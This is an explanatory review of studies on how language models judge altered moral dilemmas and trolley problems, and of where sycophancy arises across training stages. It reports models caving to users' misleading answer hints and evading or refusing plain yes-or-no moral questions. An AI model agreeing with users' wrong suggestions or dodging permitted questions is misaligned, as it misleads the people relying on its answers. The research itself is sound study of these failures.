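When the scenario was changed so that the prisoners had been rightfully convicted, people's average rating fell by 3.95 points, but GPT-4o-mini's fell by only 0.05. The model rated running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one. Across all 30 scenarios, people's average rating changed sign eight times, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

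| Rater | Average shift per scenario | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The correlations on the originals were 0.97 to 0.99, but a model could score very highly just by telling the good acts from the bad, since people found 16 of them clearly good and the other 14 clearly bad. The rewording removed that easy distinction, and all four models then agreed with people much less.

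The evidence is strongest for the two OpenAI models, whose ratings before and after the change were significantly more alike than people's. For Llama and Centaur, that difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Schröder and colleagues therefore also compared these two with people by predicting each scenario's reworded rating from its original one. Separate prediction lines for people and the model fitted better than a single shared line, both for Llama (p = 0.007) and for Centaur (p = 0.003). Centaur, which was trained on millions of human responses, did no better than Llama at this task.

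Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. When "helped a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection" became "into a busy intersection", people still rated the act 1.76 on average, so some of them may also have missed the change. They disagreed widely about the rightfully convicted prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93 on an eight-point scale. An average close to zero may therefore combine strong opinions on both sides, and a model that gives a firm rating is not necessarily wrong.

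### Why an unmoved rating is a different error

In the altered surgeon riddle, "mother" must come from the original because nothing in the new prompt supports it. The source of the 3.81 rating for the rightfully convicted prisoners is less clear, because two different processes would produce the same number. The model may have retrieved a judgement about wrongful convictions, or it may approve of campaigns on behalf of prisoners in general and have rated the new sentence on its own content.

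Unlike puzzles, these scenarios also have no original with a famous answer. Schröder and colleagues argue that text like theirs is frequent in training data, but they did not measure this, and questionnaire items don't usually circulate with their average ratings. Psychological tests with famous answers give clearer cases of recitation. Schröder and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues on theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a character believes about something hidden from view, such as an object in a container. When the researchers made the container transparent, so that the character could see inside, models ignored the change and gave absurd answers.

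Testing the prisoner sentence without an adverb would help to show what went wrong. If GPT-4o-mini again gave a rating of about 3.8 to a campaign to release "convicted prisoners", the rest of the sentence determines the rating and neither adverb matters much. If the rating were close to zero, the model must have treated "rightfully" much as it treats "wrongfully". That would resemble GPT-4's tendency to decode "of their owl" as "of their own", because "wrongfully convicted" is far more common than "rightfully convicted".

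The prompt makes this mistake harder to excuse as an innocent correction, because it told both people and models that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that surprising words "are not errors". A model that silently corrected "shave" to "shame" was going against that instruction. The ant puzzle came with no such warning about its odd phrase.

The three accounts do not explain all the scenarios equally well. Each is plausible for the prisoners. Campaigns to free the innocent are more common in print, "campaign" and "release" suggest a good cause, and raters may have favoured sympathetic replies about prisoners. The briefcase fits the frequency account well, because readers would strongly expect the word "owner", and it fits the cue account if "tried to locate" already suggests an honest finder. The script account explains little here, because raters are unlikely to have had a settled position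 on briefcases, lifts or beards.

A simple frequency account does not easily explain the marathon result. Ordinary competitors run the course in order to win, and text about marathons must describe this far more often than shortcuts, so a model that followed the most common case should have approved. To explain the −3.90 rating, the frequency account has to assume that the model strongly remembers the particular sentence about cheating. The cue account has to assume only that "in order to win", in a list of acts to rate for their ethics, suggests foul play.

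GPT-4o-mini did respond to some changes. Its rating of the traps rose by 2.37 points when "stray cats" was changed to "rats", its largest shift on any scenario, though it still judged the act unethical. The effect of a changed word therefore varies by scenario. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Schröder and colleagues' conclusion, that models generalize by similarity of text and not of meaning, because replacing "stray cats" with "rats" is about as small an edit as replacing "owner" with "key".

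### Moral verdicts that move too easily

Other experiments found that small changes can move moral verdicts considerably. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models reversed their verdicts in 21% to 27% of cases when the perspective shifted, and in 9% to 12% when edits pushed towards blaming or excusing someone. Schröder and colleagues also cite a study by Garcia and colleagues in which the framing of a scenario affected models' moral judgements more than people's.

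A fixed response to moral topics is unlikely to be the general explanation for these results, because a fixed response would not change with the perspective. The cue account fits better. If a word's influence depends on how strongly it suggests a verdict, changing the perspective can change a model's answer even when changing whether the prisoners were guilty does not. But the experiments used different models and scenarios, and models could still have fixed responses to a few much-discussed dilemmas.

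### Whether moral errors are a separate kind

The transfusion replies closely resemble the errors on logic puzzles. Both include details that belong only to the original problem, such as a refusal that nobody made or remainders that nobody needed. Malek and colleagues' method of looking for such leftovers would work on medical cases with little change. The ratings are different because there is no solution to copy and often no single right answer.

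Evidence from models' internals also gives little reason to expect a separate mechanism for moral judgments. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) compared pairs of short phrases that differed by one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved a moral standard, and others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They copied the output of individual attention heads from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

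Researchers identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for moral verdicts in each of 14 open models. When the prompt included the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on other kinds of verdict as on moral verdicts (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whether the standard was moral or not.

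If models judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same components, a word such as "rightfully" could lose its influence on both judgments in the same way. We would then expect ratings of etiquette or prudence to also stay the same when such a word changes the scenario, but Schröder and colleagues did not test this. Liga and colleagues did not test altered dilemmas, so their result concerns how models reach verdicts in general, not why they recite one.

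Half of the models Liga and colleagues tested were base models and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same ones, and the pattern held in both. But the researchers gave the tuned models plain text to complete, without the format that marks a conversation with a user, so a response the models had been trained to give in conversations might not have appeared. The result would be stronger evidence against the script account if the tuned models had been answering as chatbots.

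## The trolley problem: does preference training supply a script?

According to the strongest form of the script account, preference training teaches a model to answer moral questions in one way, by weighing several principles, mentioning rights and harm, and admitting that the choice is hard. The topic alone would trigger this response, no matter how rare the particular dilemma is in the training text.

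*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), published by the research organization FAR AI, makes an early version of the argument. It found that some models had similar preferences, and suggested that training on human preferences "might instill specific strong preferences in them", even where common sense gives no obvious answer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues go further in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026). They use the term "moral ventriloquism" for a model picking up the language of mature moral reasoning from its training, but not the reasoning itself.

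In one study, 13 models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, each posed in three kinds of prompt. Another model sorted the replies into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' replies, compared with about 20% of human replies. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and the kind of prompt made no significant difference.

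Kasat and colleagues describe the replies as logically indistinguishable, but their scores measure only the type of reason a model gives. Two replies can both appeal to universal rights and recommend opposite actions. Some models also chose actions that fitted poorly with their stated reasons, so the shared style of reasoning did not determine the action. Type of training had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.065), but none of the 13 models appears to be an untuned base model, so the comparison could not show how models answer without post-training.

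A script is also easy to confuse with an answer that is just common, such as "pull the lever" for the trolley problem. Unlike a common answer, which belongs to one dilemma, a script should appear across many. It should also stay the same when someone changes a decisive detail, and be weaker or absent in the base model.

### A thousand requests for each dilemma

The best-known figures on ChatGPT and the trolley problem come from Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* They also used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Their prompts named each dilemma without describing it. One began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" then asked for a yes-or-no answer and the number of people who would die. They sent each prompt 1,000 times to GPT-4o and 1,000 times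 to o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

A "yes" answer means sacrificing one person to save five, which utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would usually favour. Excluding refusals, o1-mini answered yes about 57 percentage points more often than GPT-4o on the trolley problem and 60 points more often on the footbridge problem. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed the outright refusals to restrictions on violent content. They also asked whether better logical ability makes models more susceptible to moral arithmetic.

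o1-mini's near-unanimous "yes" looks like a set response, but all three accounts predict it. The prompt contained no details of the case, so the model could answer only from what it remembered about the trolley problem. GPT-4o's evasions are more interesting for the script account, because the prompt had asked for a plain yes or no and more than a quarter of the replies gave neither.

### The replication

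In March 2026 Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then varied the wording (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, 2026). OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used o3-mini and o3 as the reasoning models, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini answered yes to the original trolley prompt 99.2% of the time, the same rate as o1-mini. GPT-4o-mini isn't a reasoning model, so a model does not need to reason at length to give this answer consistently. Himmelreich then sent each of seven wordings to each model 100 times. The table gives the percentage of replies in favour of pulling the lever.

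| Wording of the trolley prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Dilemma described, not named | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Described, with "No or Yes" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
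| "Should I NOT pull the lever?" | 55 | 9 | 100 | 89 |

GPT-4o evaded or refused in 69 of 100 replies to the original wording, but in none when Himmelreich described the dilemma. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models therefore disappeared. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's figure was low because the request for advice ("Should I...?") triggered safety refusals. He also concludes that all four models favour pulling the lever once the prompt's confusing features are removed.

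The explanation is incomplete, because the described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o always answered it. GPT-4o also answered the version about permissibility, which names the trolley problem. Neither the name nor the request for advice was enough to cause the evasions, so they may have required both. Himmelreich's supplement also prints both of these prompts without the request for a number of deaths, and that omission may have made GPT-4o more likely to answer.

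GPT-4o's responses to "Should you pull the lever?" are further evidence against the idea that it has one underlying answer. It evaded this question only 3 times in 100, but said no 59 times. In the negated version, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still said yes 91 times. It seems to have repeated the word even though this reversed its verdict. The two reasoning models changed their yes-or-no answer, so their verdict stayed the same.

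The footbridge results differ more between models.

| Wording of the footbridge prompt | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o-mini: yes | o3-mini: yes (refused) | o3: yes (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7 | 2 (86) | 5 (55) |
| "No or Yes" | 0 | 0 | 2 (52) | 6 (28) |
| Dilemma described | 0 | 0 | 71 (0) | 43 (30) |
| "Is it morally permissible...?" | 0 | 92 | 53 (0) | 9 (3) |

Part of the original finding held here, because the reasoning models were more willing to push the man when the prompt described the situation. But GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure in the table. It called pushing permissible 92 times in 100, yet almost never recommended it when asked "Should I?"

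GPT-4o does not give the same verdict in all dilemmas about sacrificing one person for five. In the described versions, it always recommended pulling the lever and never recommended pushing the man. The numbers of lives were the same, so the means of killing must have changed the answer. This is not strong evidence that the model weighs such details, because the footbridge dilemma is also famous and the usual answer is not to push. The model could have learned a separate common answer for each case. o3-mini recommended pushing 71% of the time, which is harder to explain as recitation because it departs from the usual answer.

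Himmelreich suggests that naming the trolley problem risks activating "trained defaults", and worries that a default is "not responsive to the features of the case". His results give some reason for this worry, but he never changed a feature that should reverse the verdict on the trolley problem. He used different wordings to ask different questions about the same dilemma, so his results don't show whether models would detect that a change had removed the dilemma.

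### Refusals and stock phrases

The evasive replies come closest to what the script account describes. In Himmelreich's first run of 1,000 trolley requests, 436 of GPT-4o's replies contained refusal language, but 299 of those still discussed the dilemma. A typical one apologized for not giving a simple answer and mentioned "complex moral considerations". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on dilemmas from earlier psychological studies. The models occasionally declined with another stock phrase, that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences. The researchers then asked them to choose one of the options and used that answer.

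Wording can also trigger a response meant for a different subject. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, Himmelreich found 28 replies in which o1-mini treated the footbridge dilemma as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services, which it never did for the trolley prompts. A question about pushing someone off a bridge presumably resembles the messages for which OpenAI had trained the model to offer help. This fits the script account well, because the model has attached a set reply to a subject. But the model seems to have misidentified the subject because of a few words, as the cue account would predict.

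A refusal triggered by the topic should also persist when the prompt changes slightly, but the refusals often did not. When Himmelreich swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the footbridge prompt, o3's refusals fell from 55 to 28 in 100. GPT-4o also answered less often over time. It said yes to the original trolley prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although OpenAI's service reported the same version of the model. The rate had hardly changed within the first session. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around the model. If he is right, some refusals that seem to result from preference training may have come from that software instead.

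Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 scenarios from the online game Absurd Trolley Problems and told them to answer "without evasion" so that they would give verdicts. Every model pulled the lever in the original problem. Every model also pulled it when doing so would kill the person at the lever instead of the five, which only 38% of the game's players chose to do. But none pulled it when the trolley was heading towards nothing and pulling would be a prank, and most did not pull it to save their best friend when a stranger was on the other track.

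The models were therefore not pulling the lever whenever a problem mentioned a trolley. These scenarios are still a weak test of recitation, because most offer a real choice, unlike the altered trolley problem in which the five people are already dead. Some of the wordings Ding and colleagues print are also garbled. In one, the trolley is heading towards "one guy", and the lever kills him "instead of five". It is hard to say what the right answer would be or how a model interpreted the question.

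### Base models and post-trained models

The clearest evidence that post-training creates a moral habit comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025). They studied omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would be no worse, and yes–no bias, a preference for one of those two answers whatever the question.

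*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies by Cheung and colleagues. In the first, 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models favoured inaction in the dilemmas more than people did, and answered "no" more often. The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions, and the models' biases remained. The third used everyday conflicts based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

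According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question in the Reddit scenarios produced an average difference of 4.6 percentage points between people's yes and no answers. For the four models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. In the problems about helping others, both people and models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action. When it required none, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99.25% of the time.

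The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the pretrained model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, showed neither. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

This meets more of the conditions for a script than anything else in the moral studies. The habit is absent in the base model, appears across many dilemmas, and persists when a question is reversed. However, the base model may appear unbiased only because it understood the questions poorly and answered at random, saying yes about half the time to every version. Centaur makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since it had learned to answer questions of this kind and still lacked the biases. But all three models belong to one family, and the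 comparison does not separate the effects of preference training from those of the instruction tuning that normally comes before it.

The biases also can't explain recited answers to the trolley problem. When the five people on the track are already dead, the recited answer is to pull the lever. A model with a strong preference for inaction (omission bias), or for the word "no", would leave the lever alone, which is the right answer in this version.

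### A moral habit or a habit of answering

The yes–no bias may have little to do with morality. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that answers no to "do you approve?" may be rejecting the action, but it may also favour the word "no" or the option printed last. To separate these explanations, Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved of or opposed the action, and whether "yes" was printed first or second.

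Let d be the model's probability of endorsing an action when "yes" expresses the endorsement, minus the probability when "no" expresses it. A model with a settled view scores zero. The effects of the word and its position are then

word = (d_yes first + d_no first) / 2,

position = (d_yes first − d_no first) / 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had a d of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's figures are −0.70 for the effect of the word and −0.21 for the effect of its position, which implies a d of about −0.49 when "no" came first. The model was far less likely to endorse an action when that meant saying "yes". When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, he found no clear preference for rejecting actions.

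Some newer models had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a d close to zero but favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, when Huang used neutral letters. Cheung and colleagues had found a preference for the negative verdict. When Huang let the models state their decisions in free text, two families of judging models agreed on the decision in 99.3% of the cases that both scored, and the decisions largely matched the tested models' ratings of the same actions. Those ratings ranged from strong support to strong opposition across the dilemmas, so the models did not give the same verdict on every dilemma. Huang tested no base models, so his results don't show when the tested models acquired their habits with words.

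Omission bias also varies too much to be a single habit shared by all chatbots. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticized the 13 dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues as too few, and built 218 pairs of their own. In one pair, a friend can kill an injured deer to end its suffering. The friend waits for an instruction to kill it in the first version, and will kill it unless someone objects in the second. If nobody speaks, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so a model that advises doing nothing in both shows omission bias.

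The rate was 55% for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 6% for its Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models had lower rates in each of the three families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes. They chose dilemmas that tend to bring out the bias, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random set. The design also can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. GPT-4o-mini gave this double "no" in 45% of pairs, although it had almost always said yes to Himmelreich's trolley prompts.

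Answer format can also change verdicts on everyday conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compared prompts that asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to a separate system message, or removed them. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time, so when a base model and a chatbot are tested in different formats, a difference in their verdicts may not reflect a difference in moral outlook.

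### What the other comparisons with base models found

Researchers often leave out base models because they think a model must follow instructions to be evaluated reliably. For this reason, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared only post-trained versions of the open OLMo models.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested both base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3. It compared how each model judged an option that broke a moral rule with how likely the model was to choose that option when told to act. Over 359 scenarios, the base model gave the forbidden option 4.1 percentage points more probability when acting than when judging. The post-trained model had a gap in the same direction. Preference training also shifted the model 1.1 points towards the advantageous option, even when nothing was at stake. On these figures, preference training slightly changed a tendency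 that pretraining had already produced.

The format nearly led to a faulty comparison. When the researchers tested the post-trained model in its own chat format, the results changed what they could claim. They do not treat the base model's figure as a validated comparison.

Some internal evidence points the same way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions across 14 models and found that the base models' internal vectors already separated kinds of moral language in ways that matched human labels. Post-training changed this structure selectively, and differently in each model family. A base model that distinguishes care from loyalty may still lack a set reply to dilemmas, so the finding limits the script account but doesn't refute it.

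The closest study of when models learn a position used political questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and saved versions during training. They tested each version on 550 questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, a form of instruction tuning. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model became only one point more neutral and 15 points more supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat models were copying GPT-3.5, whose often neutral replies made up the data.

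Preference training on a standard dataset then changed less, which they attribute to the similarity of the preferred and rejected replies. Still, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, and all three of their methods made the models less neutral on the three topics they tabulate, by 5 to 24 points. If moral dilemmas behave like political questions, which nobody has shown, a model could learn to hedge by imitating another chatbot, and preference training could even weaken the habit. Post-training would then supply the script, but at the imitation stage rather than during preference training.

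### The missing test on altered dilemmas

None of these experiments changed a decisive detail of a dilemma and then gave it to both a base model and its post-trained version. Cheung and colleagues come closest to finding a script, but their rewordings were meant to keep the dilemma the same. Soffer and colleagues changed decisive facts in their medical cases but did not test base models. The evidence supports the claim that post-training teaches models ways of hedging and answering, but does not show that it makes them give an old verdict to an altered dilemma.

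The test would not need many prompts. Let L be the log-odds of pulling the lever against leaving it alone, and measure the influence of the changed detail as

D = L(five living people) − L(five dead people).

As an invented example, suppose a base model has an L of 1 for the original problem and −1 for the altered one, so D is 2. If preference training raises both values by 2, to 3 and 1, the model will now recite the memorized answer to the altered problem, but D is still 2, so the altered detail has as much influence as before. The training has only made the model favor pulling the lever more in both versions. If the values instead become 3 and 2.8, D falls to 0.2, and the model gives nearly the same reply whether or not there is anyone left to save. Only this second result would show the insensitivity that the script account requires, but a count of wrong answers would look similar in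 both cases.

A footbridge dilemma with a sandbag in place of the man would be a useful check, because the right answer would be to push the sandbag and the recited answer would be to leave it alone. A model that had merely learned to favour "yes" would pass this test and fail the trolley version. A model with a set verdict for each famous dilemma would fail both. Comparing that model with its base model would show whether it had learned the verdicts from raters or from the many pages that discuss the original dilemmas.

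## Misleading hints followed through the stages of training

Nobody has followed an altered dilemma from a base model to the finished chatbot, but several groups have done this for a simpler error. When a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model that would have answered correctly often switches to B. Researchers call this tendency to agree with mistaken users sycophancy. Many blame preference training, because human raters can prefer replies that agree with them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) asks whether post-training creates the tendency or only changes when it appears and how strong it is. The script account includes a similar claim about recited answers, so the paper's methods are relevant here even though its questions are not altered versions of famous puzzles.

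### The questions and the hints

The experiment used multiple-choice questions from four existing tests of knowledge and reasoning, each asked with and without a cue, which is text pointing to a particular wrong option. The cue was a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example showing the same question with the wrong answer.

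A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and chooses the cued option with it. The caving rate is the share of such switches among the questions it answers correctly without the cue. Since this ignores smaller shifts, Gupta and colleagues also measured susceptibility:

Δp = P(cued option | question with cue) − P(cued option | question alone).

If a cue raises the probability of a wrong option from 0.05 to 0.40 while the right option stays ahead at 0.50, the model has not caved, but its susceptibility, the increase in the wrong option's probability, is 0.35. Most answers were read from the probabilities of the option letters, so for those the models could not write out their reasoning first. Post-trained models caved to all four types of cue, at rates from 4% to 98%.

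The study covers six model families. Two of them, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, have public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and first goes through instruction tuning. It is then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning rewarded by automatic checks.

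### Eight heads that undo the error

To find the components responsible, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a question with the cue, replaced one attention head's output at the last token with its output from a run without the cue, and checked whether the model gave the right answer again. They ranked the heads in the middle layers this way, then patched the best eight together on other questions. This restored the right answer in 92% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8% of cases. In the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the best eight restored it in only 44%, so the effect is spread across more heads in that model.

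The four types of cue seem to use the same heads. When the researchers chose heads using three types and tested them on the fourth, patching still restored 60% to 98% of the answers in the two models they tried.

A reader is a head that usually attends most to the letter of the cued option. A writer is a head that attends mostly to other tokens but matters when patched. These labels suggest that readers pick up the hint and pass it to writers, but that route was tested only in Gemma 2 2B, where random heads from the same layers also acted through the writers. A reader may also attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it for some reason other than the hint.

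Patching may also restore the right answer through heads that had nothing to do with the hint, because heads that help produce an answer carry the right one when the hint is absent. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by swapping the labels of two options in prompts with no opinion, so that the right answer moved from D to B, for example. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered both when the labels changed and when a user stated an opinion, so they probably retrieve answers in general. A group in earlier layers mattered only when there was an opinion. Gupta and colleagues' main writer in that model is in layer 17 and two of their three readers are in later layers, so part of their circuit may be used to answer questions in general.

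### Putting the base model's weights back

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their original weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights into three readers and three writers. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. The instruction-tuned Tülu model followed the cue on 80% of the test questions before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. Gemma 2 2B followed it on 100% before and 95% to 99% after.

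In a positive control, copying the first twelve layers of the tuned Tülu model into its base model raised the base model's caving from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change the behaviour. The main experiment shows that the difference between the models does not lie in the weights of the restored heads. Post-training may still have changed cue-following, because those heads received their inputs from the post-trained model's other layers. The control suggests that much of the difference comes from earlier layers.

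Other evidence indicates that models can use a cue before post-training. In the Llama 3.1 base model, Gupta and colleagues scaled six middle layers' attention to the cue by factors from zero to four. Susceptibility rose at every step, from 0.05 to 0.23. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier study, which found that OLMo 2 starts to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining.

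### Why the chat format misleads

A chatbot receives its prompts in a format with special markers separating the user's turns from its own. Researchers often give the base model the same format so that the two prompts are identical. But base models have had little or no training in that format, and four of the six that Gupta and colleagues compared got only 11% to 16% of the questions right in it, even without a hint. A misleading hint could therefore change few of their answers from right to wrong.

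An extreme, made-up case shows how this can look like resistance. Suppose a base model in chat format answers A to every question. It is right whenever A is correct, and because the cued option is always wrong, it never switches to that option on those questions. Its caving rate is therefore zero, even though it ignores both the questions and the hints.

The table gives caving rates on questions that both models answered correctly without the cue, in plain text and in chat format.

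| Model | Plain text: questions | Base | Post-trained | Chat format: questions | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 69.9% | 62.4% | 37 | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 207 | 70.5% | 25.1% | 51 | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 75.1% | 58.4% | 40 | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 254 | 50.8% | 19.3% | 207 | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 294 | 24.8% | 7.8% | 88 | 20.5% | 14.8% |
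| OLMo 2 7B | 142 | 33.1% | 43.0% | 31 | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, post-training appears to increase caving to misleading hints in four models. In plain text, it significantly reduces caving in four models and increases it only in OLMo 2. That increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

A few months earlier, a study led by two of the same researchers had reached a different conclusion. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and post-trained models identical prompts. The Llama 3.1 base model switched to the cued option 11 times, and the post-trained model about 5,950 times. Four of the five base models switched very rarely, and the researchers concluded that alignment tuning, their term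 for post-training, largely shapes the weakness. The fifth was Qwen2.5 7B, one of the two base models in the later study that can answer in chat format. That later study, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gives the prompt format as one possible reason for the earlier conclusion.

The chat format's special markers may matter less than whether the base model gets as far as answering. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put base models in chat format but started each reply with "Answer:". The markers neither created nor removed sycophancy, and for most models this setup changed the preferred option's lead by less than 0.5 in log-odds compared with plain text.

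To show that preference training causes an error, researchers need checkpoints saved between the training stages and a base model that can answer the ordinary version of the questions in the format used. If they don't check that the base model can do this, its low error rate may only mean that it was not answering. The same problem applies to comparisons of moral biases in base and chat models.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

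Base models that follow hints in plain text may need only to learn the chat format to follow them in chat too. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 general examples of an assistant replying to requests, none containing a hint. On a fixed set of questions, it then chose the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time. The Tülu model trained on the full set of about 939,000 instruction examples did so 80% of the time. Even training on 200 examples of code produced rates of 81% to 91%.

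Patching the eight heads found in Meta's chat version of Llama undid 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on general examples, so the short training seems to have led the models to use components they already had. Without a cue, these models still answered only about half the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the fully tuned model.

Some of the effect appeared in the base model, without further training. When eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant came before each question, the model began to give in to the misleading hints. It did not when the same exchanges were written as questions and answers without the chat roles. On 41 questions that the model could answer in either format, it gave in on 46% with the roles and on none without them.

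These results count against the simplest explanation based on preference training, that models follow misleading hints because raters rewarded them for agreeing, since these models had received no such reward. A researcher who compared only the base model and the final chatbot in chat format could easily have concluded that human raters had caused the behaviour.

### The last stage of training

Gupta and colleagues then compared each preference-trained checkpoint with the final checkpoint trained from it by reinforcement learning. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.009 to 0.116, and 11 of the rises remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where the final stage had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning at that size.

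To find out what had changed, the researchers swapped attention patterns (the heads' weights on earlier tokens). They ran one checkpoint with the patterns that the other produced on the same prompt in six middle layers, and left everything else alone. They measured the effect as

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own),

where S is susceptibility. If the two checkpoints have susceptibilities of 0.40 and 0.50 and the swap raises the first to 0.47, M is 0.7.

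For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, regardless of which checkpoint received the other's attention patterns. A change in where the middle layers attend therefore accounts for most of the difference between the checkpoints on these questions, but the samples were small, with 57 questions for Tülu and 54 for OLMo.

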